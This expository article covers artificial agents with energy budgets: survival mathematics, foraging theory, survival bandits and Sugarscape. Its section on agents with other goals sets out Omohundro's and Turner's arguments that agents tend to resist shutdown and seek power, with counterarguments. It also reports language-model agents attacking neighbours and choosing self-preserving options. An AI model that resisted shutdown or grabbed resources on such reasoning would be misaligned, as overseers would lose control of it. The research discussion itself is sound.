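# What agents with energy budgets and upkeep objectives have learned to do

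## Energy budgets, upkeep and the ways an agent comes by its behaviour

An agent with an energy budget is an artificial agent (a simulated animal, a robot or a piece of software) that has a limited store of something, uses it up by acting, and stops when the store is empty. The store may be energy in a simulated world, charge in a battery, money in an account, computing time, or tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes and generates. Upkeep is the amount the agent must use per unit of time just to keep running.

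Researchers have built such agents since the early days of artificial intelligence. *On Reward Function for Survival* (Yoshida, 2016) traces them back to Ashby's Homeostat, a machine that stabilised its own internal state, and to Walter's simple robots, which explored a room and recharged themselves at a station. Later examples include Sugarscape, a simulated society whose members gather food by fixed rules, and Avida, in which self-copying programs compete for processor time. In more recent experiments, large language models control the agents. Current interest is partly practical, because some developers want self-funded agents, which are deployed AI agents that earn the money to pay their own running costs.

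### The balance

One line of bookkeeping underlies all of these systems:

next store = present store + intake − upkeep − cost of actions

Ruin occurs when the store reaches zero. The simulation then removes the agent, the robot stands still, or the account can pay for nothing more. *Approximating Optimal Behavioural Strategies Down to Rules-of-Thumb* (Rands, 2011) used almost exactly this equation for pairs of foraging animals. In each period an animal loses a random amount of energy, gains a random amount if it forages, and starves if its reserves fall to zero or below. Rands also capped reserves, so food beyond a full store is wasted.

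Some real numbers make the equation concrete. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct*, placed language models on a grid where standing still costs 1 unit of energy, moving one cell costs 2, and walking onto an energy source yields 50. The cost of standing still is the upkeep, and the extra unit is the price of the move. Take an agent with 4 units that is two cells from a source:

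- Step 1, it moves towards the source: 4 + 0 − 1 − 1 = 2.
- Step 2, it moves onto the source: 2 + 50 − 1 − 1 = 50.
- Step 3, it stays where it is: 50 + 0 − 1 − 0 = 49.

If the same agent had walked the other way and found nothing, its store would have fallen from 4 to 2, then 0, then −2. Agents in this world die when their store drops below zero, so the simulation would have removed it at the third step. Under Rands's rule, which counts zero as starvation, it would have died at the second. If it had stood still, it would have lasted until the fifth step but got no nearer to food.

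An agent breaks even when its expected energy intake covers all the energy it uses. In Yoshida's simulation, a battery loses 1 unit per step and gains 5 per meal, so the agent breaks even on one meal every five steps. An agent that takes in energy will still run out if it uses energy faster. In one experiment in *Conchordal* (2026), a musical simulation, agents start with 1 unit of energy, lose 0.5 per second and regain 0.4 per second multiplied by a score for consonance. An agent with a score of 0 lasts two seconds, while one with a score of 1 lasts ten because its net loss is only 0.1 per second. An agent would need a score of at least 1.25 to keep going indefinitely.

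### Fixed allowances and replenishable budgets

A fixed allowance is a budget that the agent can spend but not refill. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), for example, the prompt grants a language model a set number of tokens for a task. Every token the model generates, for reasoning or code, counts against the total, but the task description and the environment's replies do not. The model receives an updated count after each step. Because intake in the balance equation is always zero, rationing is the only skill the budget can require, and leftover tokens have no use unless the designer rewards thrift.

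Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, distinguish internal budgets, which an agent's computation uses up, from external ones, which its actions use up. They asked five leading language-model agents to keep estimating how much more budget each would need to finish a task, and found only a weak correlation, about 0.35, between how strong an agent was and how well it judged its budget.

A replenishable budget is one that the agent can refill by its own actions. In *The Energy Society* (2026), a small simulated economy, language-model agents spend energy on the tokens they use and earn it back by solving jobs. An agent that gives a wrong answer loses energy and earns nothing, and agents that solve the same job split the reward. An agent that chooses to do nothing for a day still loses a flat 10 units. Reserves matter far more here than under a fixed allowance, because they carry the agent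 through a run of failures to its next reward, and because an agent that runs out loses every later job as well as the present one. An observer can tell whether an agent that spends sparingly is pacing itself through one task or saving for a run of failures only by knowing which type of budget it has.

### Upkeep objectives and survival conditions

An upkeep objective is a goal or reward directly for keeping the agent's store in a good range. A survival condition is a rule that removes the agent when its store runs out, whether or not anyone has told it to survive. Much of the argument about "survival instincts" in machines depends on this distinction. Masumori and Ikegami imposed only a survival condition. Their prompt lists the energy requirements, the possible actions and the fact that agents without energy die, but sets no goal. *The Energy Society* uses both. Its prompts name survival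 as the agents' primary motivation and maximising energy as an objective, and an agent at zero energy shuts down until another agent donates some.

Yoshida worked out how to turn the condition into an objective. Suppose the agent's probability of surviving each step depends on its battery. The probability of surviving a whole run is the product of these probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. Standard training methods maximise sums of rewards. If the reward at each step is the logarithm of that step's survival probability, an agent that collects more reward is, to a good approximation, more likely to survive the run.

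An upkeep objective need not favour large reserves. In Yoshida's experiment the battery runs from 0 to 100, and the chance of surviving a step is exp(−(E − 60)²/1000), where E is the charge. Eating the wrong object halves that chance. At a charge of 60 survival is certain and the reward is 0. With the battery at 20 or completely full, the chance drops to about 0.2 and the reward to −1.6.

### Four sources of behaviour

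If agents in an experiment end up holding far more energy than they need, the claim that "the agents learned to hoard" can mean different things, depending on where the behaviour came from.

A programmer may have written an agent's behaviour. Rands gave each forager a switchpoint, a level of reserves below which it forages and above which it rests. A forager in a pair also goes out whenever its partner's reserves are below the partner's own switchpoint. Raising the switchpoint kept reserves further from starvation, and more pairs survived. The foragers learned nothing in this model; one with a switchpoint of 80 hoards because someone set the number to 80. Such a model can show the consequences of its rule, some of which surprised Rands. For example, the gap in reserves between partners followed no simple trend as the energy used and gained in foraging changed.

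Evolution works without anyone choosing the number. *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* lists its three requirements as replication, heritable variation and differential fitness, meaning that things copy themselves, the copies differ in ways they pass on, and some variants leave more copies than others. The variation comes from mutation, a random error in copying, and the resulting change in the population is selection. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) evolved populations of more than 60,000 agents this way. A small neural network with 10,000 to 25,000 adjustable numbers turns what each agent senses into an action. Every action uses energy and water, though resting uses the least energy, and an agent that uses too much loses health and dies. An agent that has gathered enough can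 reproduce, and its child receives the parent's numbers with a little random noise added.

This world has no reward or goal, and no agent's network changes during its life, so no individual in it learns to hoard. "Learned to hoard" could only mean that lineages whose networks happened to store resources left more descendants. Even then, the storing may have nothing to do with caution, because a parent must give part of its store to its child, and an agent that accumulates resources may simply be saving up to reproduce.

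The word "learned" fits reinforcement learning best. The agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward after each one. An algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that sets how likely it is to take each action given what it has observed, to increase the reward. Hoarding can only be interpreted alongside the reward. Keeping the battery at 100 would mean that training had failed under Yoshida's reward, but succeeded under a reward of one point per unit stored. Hoarding is informative when the reward is for something else, such as deliveries, and the agent builds up a reserve anyway because running out of energy would prevent later deliveries.

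The last source of behaviour is human text. A large language model is a neural network trained to predict what comes next in a very large body of writing. A language-model agent is a program that describes the situation to such a model in words and carries out whatever action the model names in its reply. In most of these experiments the model itself does not change while the agent runs, apart from a few notes it may carry forward, so its habits must date from before the experiment. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, the first stage, because predicting text about people requires representing their aims and temperaments. Post-training on dialogues then refines one of these characters, the helpful assistant, and the prompt sets the scene in which it acts. Marks and colleagues are unsure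 how complete this account is, and leave open whether a model might have sources of agency outside the character it plays.

Masumori and Ikegami similarly attribute their agents' behaviour to human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival. When they gave agents run by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model since replaced, plenty of food and the option to reproduce for 150 units, most reproduced close to that minimum, while a substantial minority built up larger reserves first. The prompt had asked for neither. If they are right, "learned to hoard" means roughly that people have written a great deal about saving for hard times and that the prompt resembled one of those stories. The wording of the prompt certainly affected GPT-4o's behaviour in a separate test with two starving agents and no food. It attacked its neighbour in 83.3% of trials, but in 16.7% when the prompt included a sentence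 saying it was a player in a simulation game. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from Google, attacked in half of the trials with or without that sentence.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed the text the models learned from, which that study could not do. They trained fairly small models from scratch on different mixtures of text and gave each a series of two-way choices, in which the bad option would often preserve the AI, gain it resources or keep it from being shut down. A model trained on ordinary web text picked the bad option 45% of the time. The figure was 31% with most writing about AI filtered out, and 9% with added documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of the training data. The gap narrowed after post-training but did not close. None of these models had a budget to lose, so the result is not direct evidence about hoarding, but it is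 good evidence that training text about AI systems affects how a model acts when cast as one.

In practice, an agent's behaviour can come from more than one source. A language model learns some habits from text and others from post-training, which rewards some replies over others. A programmer can also write a rule into the prompt. If agents in *The Energy Society* accumulate energy, they are following an instruction to do so.

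### A test for reliable emergence

"Emergent" is an overused word. For agents with energy budgets, it is more useful to call a behaviour emergent if no one asked for it in the rules, the reward or the prompt than to use either of two other definitions. In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère proposed in the late 1990s to reserve the word for cases where an observer who fully knows a system's local rules is still surprised by what the whole system does. By their own reckoning, the flocking of simulated birds met this test in 1987 but arguably no longer did a decade later, because everyone in computer graphics had got used to it. This makes the test awkward for comparing experiments decades apart. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses the word in another common sense, for what a group does and none of its members does alone, which would exclude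 a lone robot that takes to recharging early.

To count as reliably emergent, a behaviour should also appear across repeated runs, appear in unrelated systems, and weaken when the pressure that supposedly produced it goes away. These three conditions are harder to meet than they look.

One requirement is that nobody wrote the behaviour in. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, revised September 2026) audits 576 social simulations run with language models. Six recent models, acting as judges, flagged 50.6% of the instructions as steering the agents excessively, though this figure is rough because their agreement with human judges was only moderate. The audit's reproductions of published simulations are stronger evidence. One simulation of fake news had told its agents to show confirmation bias, and without that line the share of agents who ended up believing the story fell from 56% to 33%. Steering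 can also happen without any instruction, because a model that recognises the set-up may reproduce the textbook result. The models correctly guessed the purpose of the experiment in 65.2% of cases, and the audit names Masumori and Ikegami's Sugarscape world as one famous enough to be recognised.

Running a simulation several times helps show whether a result was luck. Bejjani and colleagues ran each of their worlds several times with different random seeds. In the largest world, agents with a built-in compass evolved the habit of walking inland for food and back to water in all four runs. Agents without a compass evolved it in only one run out of four, and that run alone would have made the compass look unnecessary. Agreement between unrelated systems is stronger evidence still, but its strength depends on how unrelated they are. Language models from rival companies have learned from much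 of the same text, so a habit that two of them share is weaker evidence than one shared by a language model and an evolved network that was never trained on text.

Removing the pressure is the most telling check on whether it causes a behaviour, and the easiest to misread. In *Conchordal*, setting the recharge rate to zero means that consonance no longer prolongs an agent's life, so any harmony that remains must have another cause. Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski (2015), in *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms*, studied evolved Avida programs that earn processor time by performing logical operations. When only one operation, EQU, still earned processor time, the programs lost most of the others. Every population kept OR, though, because its code was bound up with the code for EQU and a program could not easily lose one without damaging the other.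 So a behaviour can outlast the pressure that produced it if it is tied to something still useful. With language models, a behaviour may instead fade for a reason other than the missing pressure. Removing the threat of death usually means rewriting the prompt, and the model may be responding to the different story rather than to a safer world. A cleaner experiment would keep the wording and change only the numbers, such as the energy each step uses or the amount of food on the grid.

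## What the mathematics of survival predicts

An agent that stockpiles energy, or gambles with its last few units, may be acting sensibly or badly depending on its circumstances. One natural way to judge is to compare its behavior with the best strategy for avoiding ruin. In simple worlds, that strategy can be calculated exactly using probability theory.

### Gambler's ruin

Take an agent whose store, after upkeep, rises by one unit in each period with probability p and otherwise falls by one. Let r be the chance that the store ever drops one unit below its present level. It may drop at once, with probability 1 − p. If it rises instead, it must later drop two units, one after the other, and the chance of that is r × r. So

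r = (1 − p) + p × r²

This equation has two solutions, 1 and (1 − p)/p, and when p is above one half the smaller one is correct. To go from i units to zero, the store must drop by one unit i times over, which gives the gambler's ruin formula:

chance of eventual ruin = ((1 − p)/p)ⁱ

With p = 0.55, an agent that starts with 5 units has a 37% chance of eventual ruin. Starting with 10 units cuts the chance to 13%, and starting with 20 cuts it to 2%. If p is one half or less, ruin is certain, and a larger store only postpones it.

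Each extra unit of reserve reduces risk by less than the one before. At p = 0.55, going from 5 units to 10 removes 23 percentage points of risk, but going from 20 to 25 removes only about one. The reserve an agent needs depends heavily on its margin. At p = 0.51 it needs about 100 units to be as safe as it would be with 20 at p = 0.55. When the odds are good, small bets are also safer than large ones. An agent with 20 units that bets 5 at a time is only four losses from ruin, so at p = 0.55 its risk is 45%, compared with 2% if it bets one unit at a time.

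Most worlds also have periods when little happens. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) allows for these by letting the store rise by one, fall by one or stay the same. The chance of ruin is the chance of a fall divided by the chance of a rise, raised to the power of the starting store (or 1, if falls are at least as likely as rises). Quiet periods don't affect this result, so thrift that turns losing periods into quiet ones can be very effective. Suppose an agent starts with 9 units, gains in 50% of periods and loses in 40%. Its risk of ruin is 13%. If it saves enough effort to turn a quarter of its losing periods into quiet ones, the risk falls to 1%. Without that saving, it would need to start with about 21 units to be as safe.

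### Bold play

The advice reverses when the odds are bad and the agent has a target to reach. Suppose it has 10 units, needs 20, and wins each even-money bet with probability 0.45. If it bets one unit at a time, it has about a 12% chance of reaching 20 before zero, because losses tend to outnumber wins over many bets. If it bets everything at once, its chance is 45%.

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved in *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965) that no strategy beats bold play in any unfavourable game of this kind. Bold play means staking the whole store each time, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. According to *Subfair red-and-black with a limit*, bold play is still optimal if stakes are limited to a half, a third or a quarter of the target, but not necessarily if the limit is between a quarter and a third. Few simulated worlds let an agent stake its whole store on one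 action, so the useful lesson is only that an agent that will probably fail by playing safe should raise its stakes.

### The energy budget rule

Biologists reached a similar conclusion about hungry animals. *Risk-sensitive foraging in a tropical lizard* explains that earlier models of foraging typically assumed that animals maximise their net rate of energy gain, and ignored how much that gain varies. But a small bird that must store enough energy by dusk to survive the night can die on an evening when it falls short, even if its average gain is high.

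Let the need be R, and suppose the day's intake follows a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, a measure of how widely it varies. The bird survives if its intake is at least R, and the probability of that depends on a single number:

z = (m − R)/s

A higher z means a better chance of survival. If the mean exceeds the need, z is positive and a smaller s makes it larger, so the bird should choose the steadier food source. If the mean falls short, z is negative and a larger s brings it closer to zero, so the bird should choose the more variable one. This is the energy budget rule, which David Stephens formalised in 1981. For two sources with a mean of 10, the chances of survival are:

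| Need | Steady source (s = 1) | Variable source (s = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 98% |
| 8 | 98% | 66% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 12 | 2% | 34% |
| 20 | 0% | 2% |

The rule can also justify choosing a source with a lower average intake, which would look like a mistake to an observer who judged the bird by that average. When the bird needs 8, a steady source with a mean of 9 gives it an 84% chance of survival, better than the variable source with a mean of 10.

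In the founding experiment, Caraco and colleagues let small birds called yellow-eyed juncos choose between two feeders that gave the same number of seeds on average. One always gave the same amount and the other varied. The birds preferred the steady feeder when their energy budget was high and the variable one when it was low, according to *Irrational risk aversion in an ant*.

Later results fit the rule much less well. *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* reports that rats spent less time in patches with variable rewards when travel between patches was short, and equal time in both kinds when travel was long, which made food harder to get. The shift was in the predicted direction, but the rats never preferred the risky patches. *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice* reports a shift in the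 opposite direction. Mice with free access to food and water chose equally between a safe and a risky supply of sugar solution, while mice deprived of either preferred the safe one. *Risk-sensitive foraging does not explain condition-dependent choices in settling reef fish larvae* reports that the rule also failed to explain the choices of young reef fish, though more sophisticated versions fit the data better.

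Part of the trouble is that it is hard to tell which animals have a low budget. The mouse result contradicts the rule only if deprivation amounts to a negative energy budget, and a hungry mouse that can expect enough food by the end of the day does not have one in Stephens's sense. The rule also involves more than a single switch in preference. Lim and colleagues, whose reformulation the ant study describes, argue that animals should become indifferent to risk again when their budgets are very low or very high. The top and bottom rows of the table show that the choice of source hardly matters when survival is nearly certain or nearly hopeless. So the rule is a poor general guide to animals, but its arithmetic holds for any agent with one deadline and a known need. Experimenters can give an artificial agent both, which makes for a fairer test than most animals have had.

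### Learning without going broke

All of this assumes that the agent knows its odds. An agent that has to learn them may use up part of its store with each trial. The standard model of learning by trial is the multi-armed bandit, in which a player repeatedly chooses among several options, or arms, without knowing the average return of each. The player must divide its plays between trying arms out and using the best one found so far. In the ordinary version, a few bad plays at the start do little harm compared with the value of the information they provide. In a survival bandit, wins add to the player's store, losses reduce it, and the game stops if it reaches zero.

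*Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024) distinguishes the survival bandit, whose budget can be replenished, from the older budgeted bandit, which has a fixed budget that shrinks with every play regardless of the rewards.

Riou and colleagues tested their methods on three arms, with a starting store of 9 and up to 20,000 rounds. The last column below gives the result of applying their formula to a player who always uses the same arm.

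| Arm | Chance of losing 1 | Chance of gaining 1 | Average gain per round | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 0.10 | 13% |
| B | 5% | 10% | 0.05 | 0.2% |
| C | 60% | 40% | −0.20 | 100% |

Arm A yields the most and arm B is the safest. A player who knew this would use B until it had a comfortable store, then switch to A for the rest of the game. Someone watching only the early rounds might conclude that the player had failed to learn, because it kept choosing an arm that yields half as much as another.

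A player who does not know the odds can protect itself by splitting its store between the arms, here 3 units each, and abandoning any arm that has lost its share. The player is then ruined only if all three arms use up their shares. The chance of that is 51% for A times 12.5% for B times 100% for C, or about 6.4%. Always using B would lower the chance of ruin to 0.2%, but the player would have to know that B is the safest arm. Riou and colleagues proved that any method that beats this kind of limit on some set of arms must do worse on another.

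With splitting, an unlucky start can make the player give up on the best arm for good. Riou and colleagues therefore restart the process with larger shares whenever the store passes certain thresholds, so the player explores more as its store grows. In 200 simulated games, the store ran out in 4.5% of games with this method, compared with 10% for UCB, a standard method that favours arms whose true reward might still be high. The figure was 30% for a form of Thompson sampling, which chooses arms at random according to how likely each is to be best. The gap with Thompson sampling is large, but the gap with UCB is only 9 games against 20 and could shrink in a longer test.

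The best strategy also depends on how many rounds remain. If a player can lose at most one unit per round, it cannot run out once its store exceeds the number of rounds left, so it should then maximise its income. Before that point, how much income to give up for safety is partly a matter of preference, and *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* lets the user set it.

### Agents with other goals

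Most designers build an agent to do a job, not only to avoid ruin. Whether the job alone gives the agent a reason to keep running and gather resources is much disputed. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that it does for almost any goal. His accompanying talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess well. If someone turns it off, it plays no more games, so its goal gives it a reason to resist. More space, time, energy and matter would help it play better, so it also has a reason to acquire them and use them efficiently. Omohundro called such tendencies drives, and expected them in any sufficiently advanced system "unless explicitly counteracted". The general claim that very different goals favour the same intermediate steps is called instrumental convergence.

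The argument assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, meaning that it gives every outcome a value and picks the action with the highest average value. Omohundro defends this assumption by arguing that other agents can exploit anyone who violates it. For example, a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel between the three. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, doubts that such pressures turn every capable agent into a utility maximiser, but adopts the assumption to see what follows.

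*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of the argument into a theorem. In a simple case, an agent can either shut down now or carry on and then settle permanently in one of two other states. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three final states in six ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only two of them. In the other four, an agent that cares about the long run should stay on. With nine states to settle in instead of two, it should stay on in nine cases out of ten.

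In the theorem, "most reward functions" means that if you take any set of rewards and shuffle which state gets which, at least as many shuffles favour the side with more options as favour the other side. Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there on, averaged over many possible goals. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. In their larger example, the video game Pac-Man, most ways of rewarding the states favour avoiding the ghosts, even though most of them are nothing like the game's own scoring.

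These proofs cover agents that act optimally in worlds with a finite number of states, all of which they can observe. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results to a much wider range of decision-makers, including non-optimal ones, as long as changing some setting can redirect them towards different outcomes. The original work conjectures but does not prove that such agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others, which is the claim most relevant to energy budgets.

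In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects to the counting of states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. Because Dreamland has more options than the rest of the world, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. If a sensible agent would treat Dreamland much like shutdown, the number of states on each side is a poor guide to what it will do. Thorstad also doubts that shuffled rewards describe agents anyone is likely to build. A person who values helping an old lady across the road and abhors robbing her could not easily have had the opposite values, and training similarly makes some goals far more likely than others.

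A further objection is that a resource can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it by every available means. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but he does not rob banks, because he has other values. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* finds that randomly chosen desires do create some biases, including one towards choices that leave less to chance. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which defends a form of the convergence argument against Gallow, concedes that a prediction requires knowing an incentive's strength as well as its direction.

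Tarsney identifies another limit, which is that one often cannot say which of two positions gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. In the second, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each. An agent that would be happy with either of two outcomes prefers the first position, which guarantees it one of them. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 3/5 chance instead of 1/2. Tarsney still finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, and expects the claim to predict behaviour best where an agent has a good chance of near-total control.

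Agents with energy budgets avoid some of these difficulties. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the convergence argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. A gambler's-ruin world provides at least a measurable candidate, since each extra unit cuts the chance of ruin by a known amount. We also don't have to count states to show that such an agent has a reason to avoid ruin. If it can score only while it runs, and expects to score more than it loses, then ruin is bad for it whatever it is scoring. But this reason applies only until the agent's work is done. A chess robot that only has to win the current game has no use for charge beyond the final move.

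### When it pays to compete

An agent can gain power without taking it from anyone. In Tarsney's example, each of several friends ordering a pizza could have any topping by asking, because the others would give way. When agents want different things and will not defer to one another, one agent's power comes at least partly at the expense of others. This often happens when agents compete for food that only one of them can eat.

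Whether an agent should attack a neighbour depends on how much energy it has stored. Suppose an attack yields 5 units 90% of the time and kills the attacker otherwise. At p = 0.55, an agent with 5 units faces a 37% risk of ruin if it leaves its neighbour alone, but attacking lowers its total risk of dying to 22%. For an agent with 20 units, the same attack raises the risk from 2% to 11%. An agent whose only goal is survival should therefore attack when its store is low and leave its neighbour alone when its store is high.

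### Four predictions

An agent that responds well to the threat of ruin, and can refill its budget, should do the following:

- It should hold reserves, and hold more when its income is erratic or barely covers its costs. Reserves should matter less as the end of the run approaches. The mathematics gives no reason to stockpile without limit, and a homeostatic reward, which penalises any departure from a set level, would penalise doing so.
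- It should economise on effort where this costs it little income, above all when it is close to breaking even.
- It should prefer steady income when that will cover its needs, and take more risk when it will not. The preference should fade when survival is almost certain or almost hopeless.
- It should compete for resources when they are scarce enough that the gain in safety outweighs the danger and cost of a fight, and stop when they are plentiful.

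## Sugarscape: societies of agents that follow written rules

Every agent in Sugarscape follows the same short rule for finding food and does not calculate its odds of survival. Epstein and Axtell (1996) simulated a few hundred of these agents in *Growing Artificial Societies* to see whether migration, markets and wars could arise from simple individual rules, without anyone programming the group's behaviour.

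### The rules

The world is a 50-by-50 grid whose edges join, so an agent that walks off one side comes back on the other. Each cell has a fixed capacity of 0 to 4 units of sugar. The richest cells form two peaks, with poorer cells around them and a desert of cells with no sugar. An emptied cell regains 1 unit per step until it is full.

JuliaDynamics' *Sugarscape*, a programming guide, lists the settings that the book used to study wealth. The simulation places 250 agents at random, each with 5 to 25 units of sugar. An agent's metabolism, from 1 to 4, is its upkeep per step. Its vision, from 1 to 6, is the number of cells it can see to the north, south, east and west. The agents act one at a time in random order, and each does the following:

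- It looks at its own cell and every free cell in view, and picks the one with the most sugar, or the nearest of these if there is a tie.
- It moves there and takes all the sugar.
- It burns its metabolism, and dies if it has nothing left.

Suppose an agent with 5 units and a metabolism of 2 can see free cells holding 1, 4 and 3 units. It moves to the cell with 4 and ends the step with 5 + 4 − 2 = 7. That cell will regrow only 1 unit by the next step, so the agent would lose a unit by staying. An agent with a metabolism of 1 could stay there and break even.

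The movement rule does not depend on the agent's own store, so an agent with 1 unit left would choose the same cell as an agent with 300. Unlike Rands's foragers, Sugarscape agents never stop looking for food, so a large store is not a sign of caution. Because Epstein and Axtell wrote this behaviour into the model, it can show how the behaviour affects a society, but not whether the threat of starvation makes an agent thriftier or more reckless.

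### Which agents survive

In Runestone Academy's *Sugarscape*, a textbook replication, a population of 400 falls quickly at first and then levels off at around 250. This is the carrying capacity, the number of agents that the land can support. If all 2,500 cells regrew one unit of sugar every step, they could feed 1,000 agents with an average metabolism of 2.5. The actual number is much lower because desert cells grow nothing, full cells stop growing, and many survivors collect more sugar than they burn. Overuse does no lasting damage because an empty cell regrows as fast as a half-full one, whereas an overfished stock may never recover.

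In the version of Sugarscape that comes with NetLogo, a modelling program, average vision rises and average metabolism falls as the population settles. Agents with poor vision fail to find the better cells, and agents with a high metabolism cannot meet their upkeep. No agent has children in this version, so the averages change only because some agents die.

If cells refill completely every step, agents have little reason to move, and they gather in layers along the borders between richer and poorer ground, as another NetLogo version shows. An agent that burns 3 units of sugar per step will starve on a cell that yields 2 if it cannot see a better one. If sugar regrew slowly, the same agent would have to wander and might find a peak. *Complex Systems-Sugarscape*, a replication from the University of Leicester's Centre for Interdisciplinary Science, reports that many more agents find the peaks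 when regrowth is slow.

### Migration

To produce migration, Epstein and Axtell divided the grid into northern and southern halves with alternating wet and dry seasons. Sugar regrows normally in the wet half and very slowly in the dry half. Kremer-Herman and Gupta (2023), in *Replacing Sugarscape*, rebuilt the whole model and found that agents with good vision moved to the wet half each time the seasons changed. Agents with poor vision and a low metabolism stayed where they were and lived through the dry season, which Epstein and Axtell called hibernation. Agents with poor vision and a high metabolism gathered what sugar was left and were the most likely to die.

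All these agents follow the same movement rule. The "hibernators" stay because they cannot see anywhere better, and they survive because their stores last. Without food, a store of 20 units would last 20 steps at a metabolism of 1 but only 5 at a metabolism of 4. Kremer-Herman and Gupta repeated the experiment with 20 other random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's chance events, and saw the same pattern every time.

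Crowding can also make agents migrate. The Centre for Interdisciplinary Science started its agents in a dense cluster in one corner, let them see up to 10 cells away, and slowed the regrowth of sugar. The agents spread across the grid in diagonal waves, although no agent can move diagonally. The waves disappeared when the population was about 100, and grew stronger when the agents could see further.

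### Wealth

In the basic model, agents that survive the early steps can live forever and store sugar without limit, so the distribution of wealth never settles. Epstein and Axtell's wealth experiment therefore gives each agent a maximum age of 60 to 100 steps and replaces each agent that dies with a new one with random traits. Runestone Academy's *Wealth Inequality* ran 250 agents under this rule for 500 steps. Half ended with about 20 units of sugar or less, the top quarter had about 40 or more, and the richest had over 150.

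This inequality arises because agents keep the sugar they do not burn, and differ in vision, metabolism and luck. Older agents have also had more time to accumulate sugar, so even if every agent gained exactly one unit per step, the oldest would have about 100 units more than a newcomer.

Accounts agree that wealth in Sugarscape is skewed but differ about the shape of the distribution. They usually compare it with Pareto's law, under which the share of people richer than a given amount falls by the same proportion each time that amount doubles. Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues describe the classic result as resembling a Pareto distribution in *Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies*, where a language model controls the agents in a similar world. *Agent-Based Models in Social Physics* (2018) calls the fit imperfect but maintains that the inequality does not depend on the model's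 details. Runestone Academy found a distribution closer to a lognormal with the richest end cut short. A lognormal distribution looks like a bell curve when plotted on a logarithmic scale.

The wealth distribution is cut off at the top because the rules limit how much an agent can accumulate. An agent can gain at most 3 units per step, by finding 4 and burning 1, and it lives for at most 100 steps. If it starts with 25 units, it can never hold more than 325. Pareto's law has no upper limit, and it is hard to tell one skewed curve from another over such a narrow range.

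In *The Kinetics of Wealth and the Origin of the Pareto Law*, Boghosian (2012) fitted Pareto's law to two of the book's wealth charts. The law's main parameter is the Pareto index, and a lower index means a longer tail of rich people. He got 0.36 and 0.24, while real economies seem to have indices above 1. At an index of 1.16, which corresponds to 20% of people owning 80% of the wealth, doubling a wealth threshold cuts the share of people above it by 55%, compared with only 15% at an index of 0.24. So even if the book's charts follow a Pareto curve, it differs from those economists find in real countries.

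Boghosian got a similar curve from a much simpler model with no food, movement or upkeep. Two agents meet, a fair coin decides the winner, and the loser hands over an amount equal to a fraction of the poorer agent's wealth. He argues that this captures at least some of the essentials of Sugarscape, though he accepts that Sugarscape is far more realistic. Skewed wealth is therefore weak evidence about foraging in particular, since pure chance in trading can also produce it.

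### Reproduction

In the versions with reproduction, two neighbours of opposite sex can have a child if both are of fertile age, both have at least as much sugar as they started life with, and one of them has an empty cell beside it. Each parent gives the child half of its starting amount. The child also gets a mixture of its parents' vision and metabolism, so selection can change these traits, but only these, over many generations. The movement rule that agents use to forage stays the same in every generation.

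The number of units needed to produce a child has a large effect on the population. When the Centre for Interdisciplinary Science gave agents 40 to 80 units at birth, the population settled and varied by less than 10%. When agents started with 10 to 40 units, each child took less to produce and the population grew much larger, but it rose and fell in cycles of about 120 steps, longer than any agent lives.

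Inherited wealth weakens selection. When dying agents leave their sugar to their children, the replication has more rich agents, and average vision and metabolism change more slowly. A child with poor vision can live on sugar inherited from its parents long enough to pass the poor vision on.

Epstein and Axtell also found that shortening the fertile period by 10 steps caused large swings in population, which eventually shrank. Kremer-Herman and Gupta saw such swings in their main run and in 16 of 20 others. They explain that the first agents are all the same age, so they have children at about the same time and later die at about the same time. Later generations are more mixed in age, which evens out the births and deaths.

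Lawson and Park (2000), in *Asynchronous Time Evolution in an Artificial Society Mode*, suspected that the population swings came from the simulation's shared clock instead. They could not reproduce one of the book's charts of the swings. In their own version, large swings appeared when every agent acted once per step, as in the book, but mostly vanished when each agent acted at random moments. With random timing, only 4 of 100 random seeds produced lasting swings on a 50 by 50 grid, and none did on a grid four times as large.

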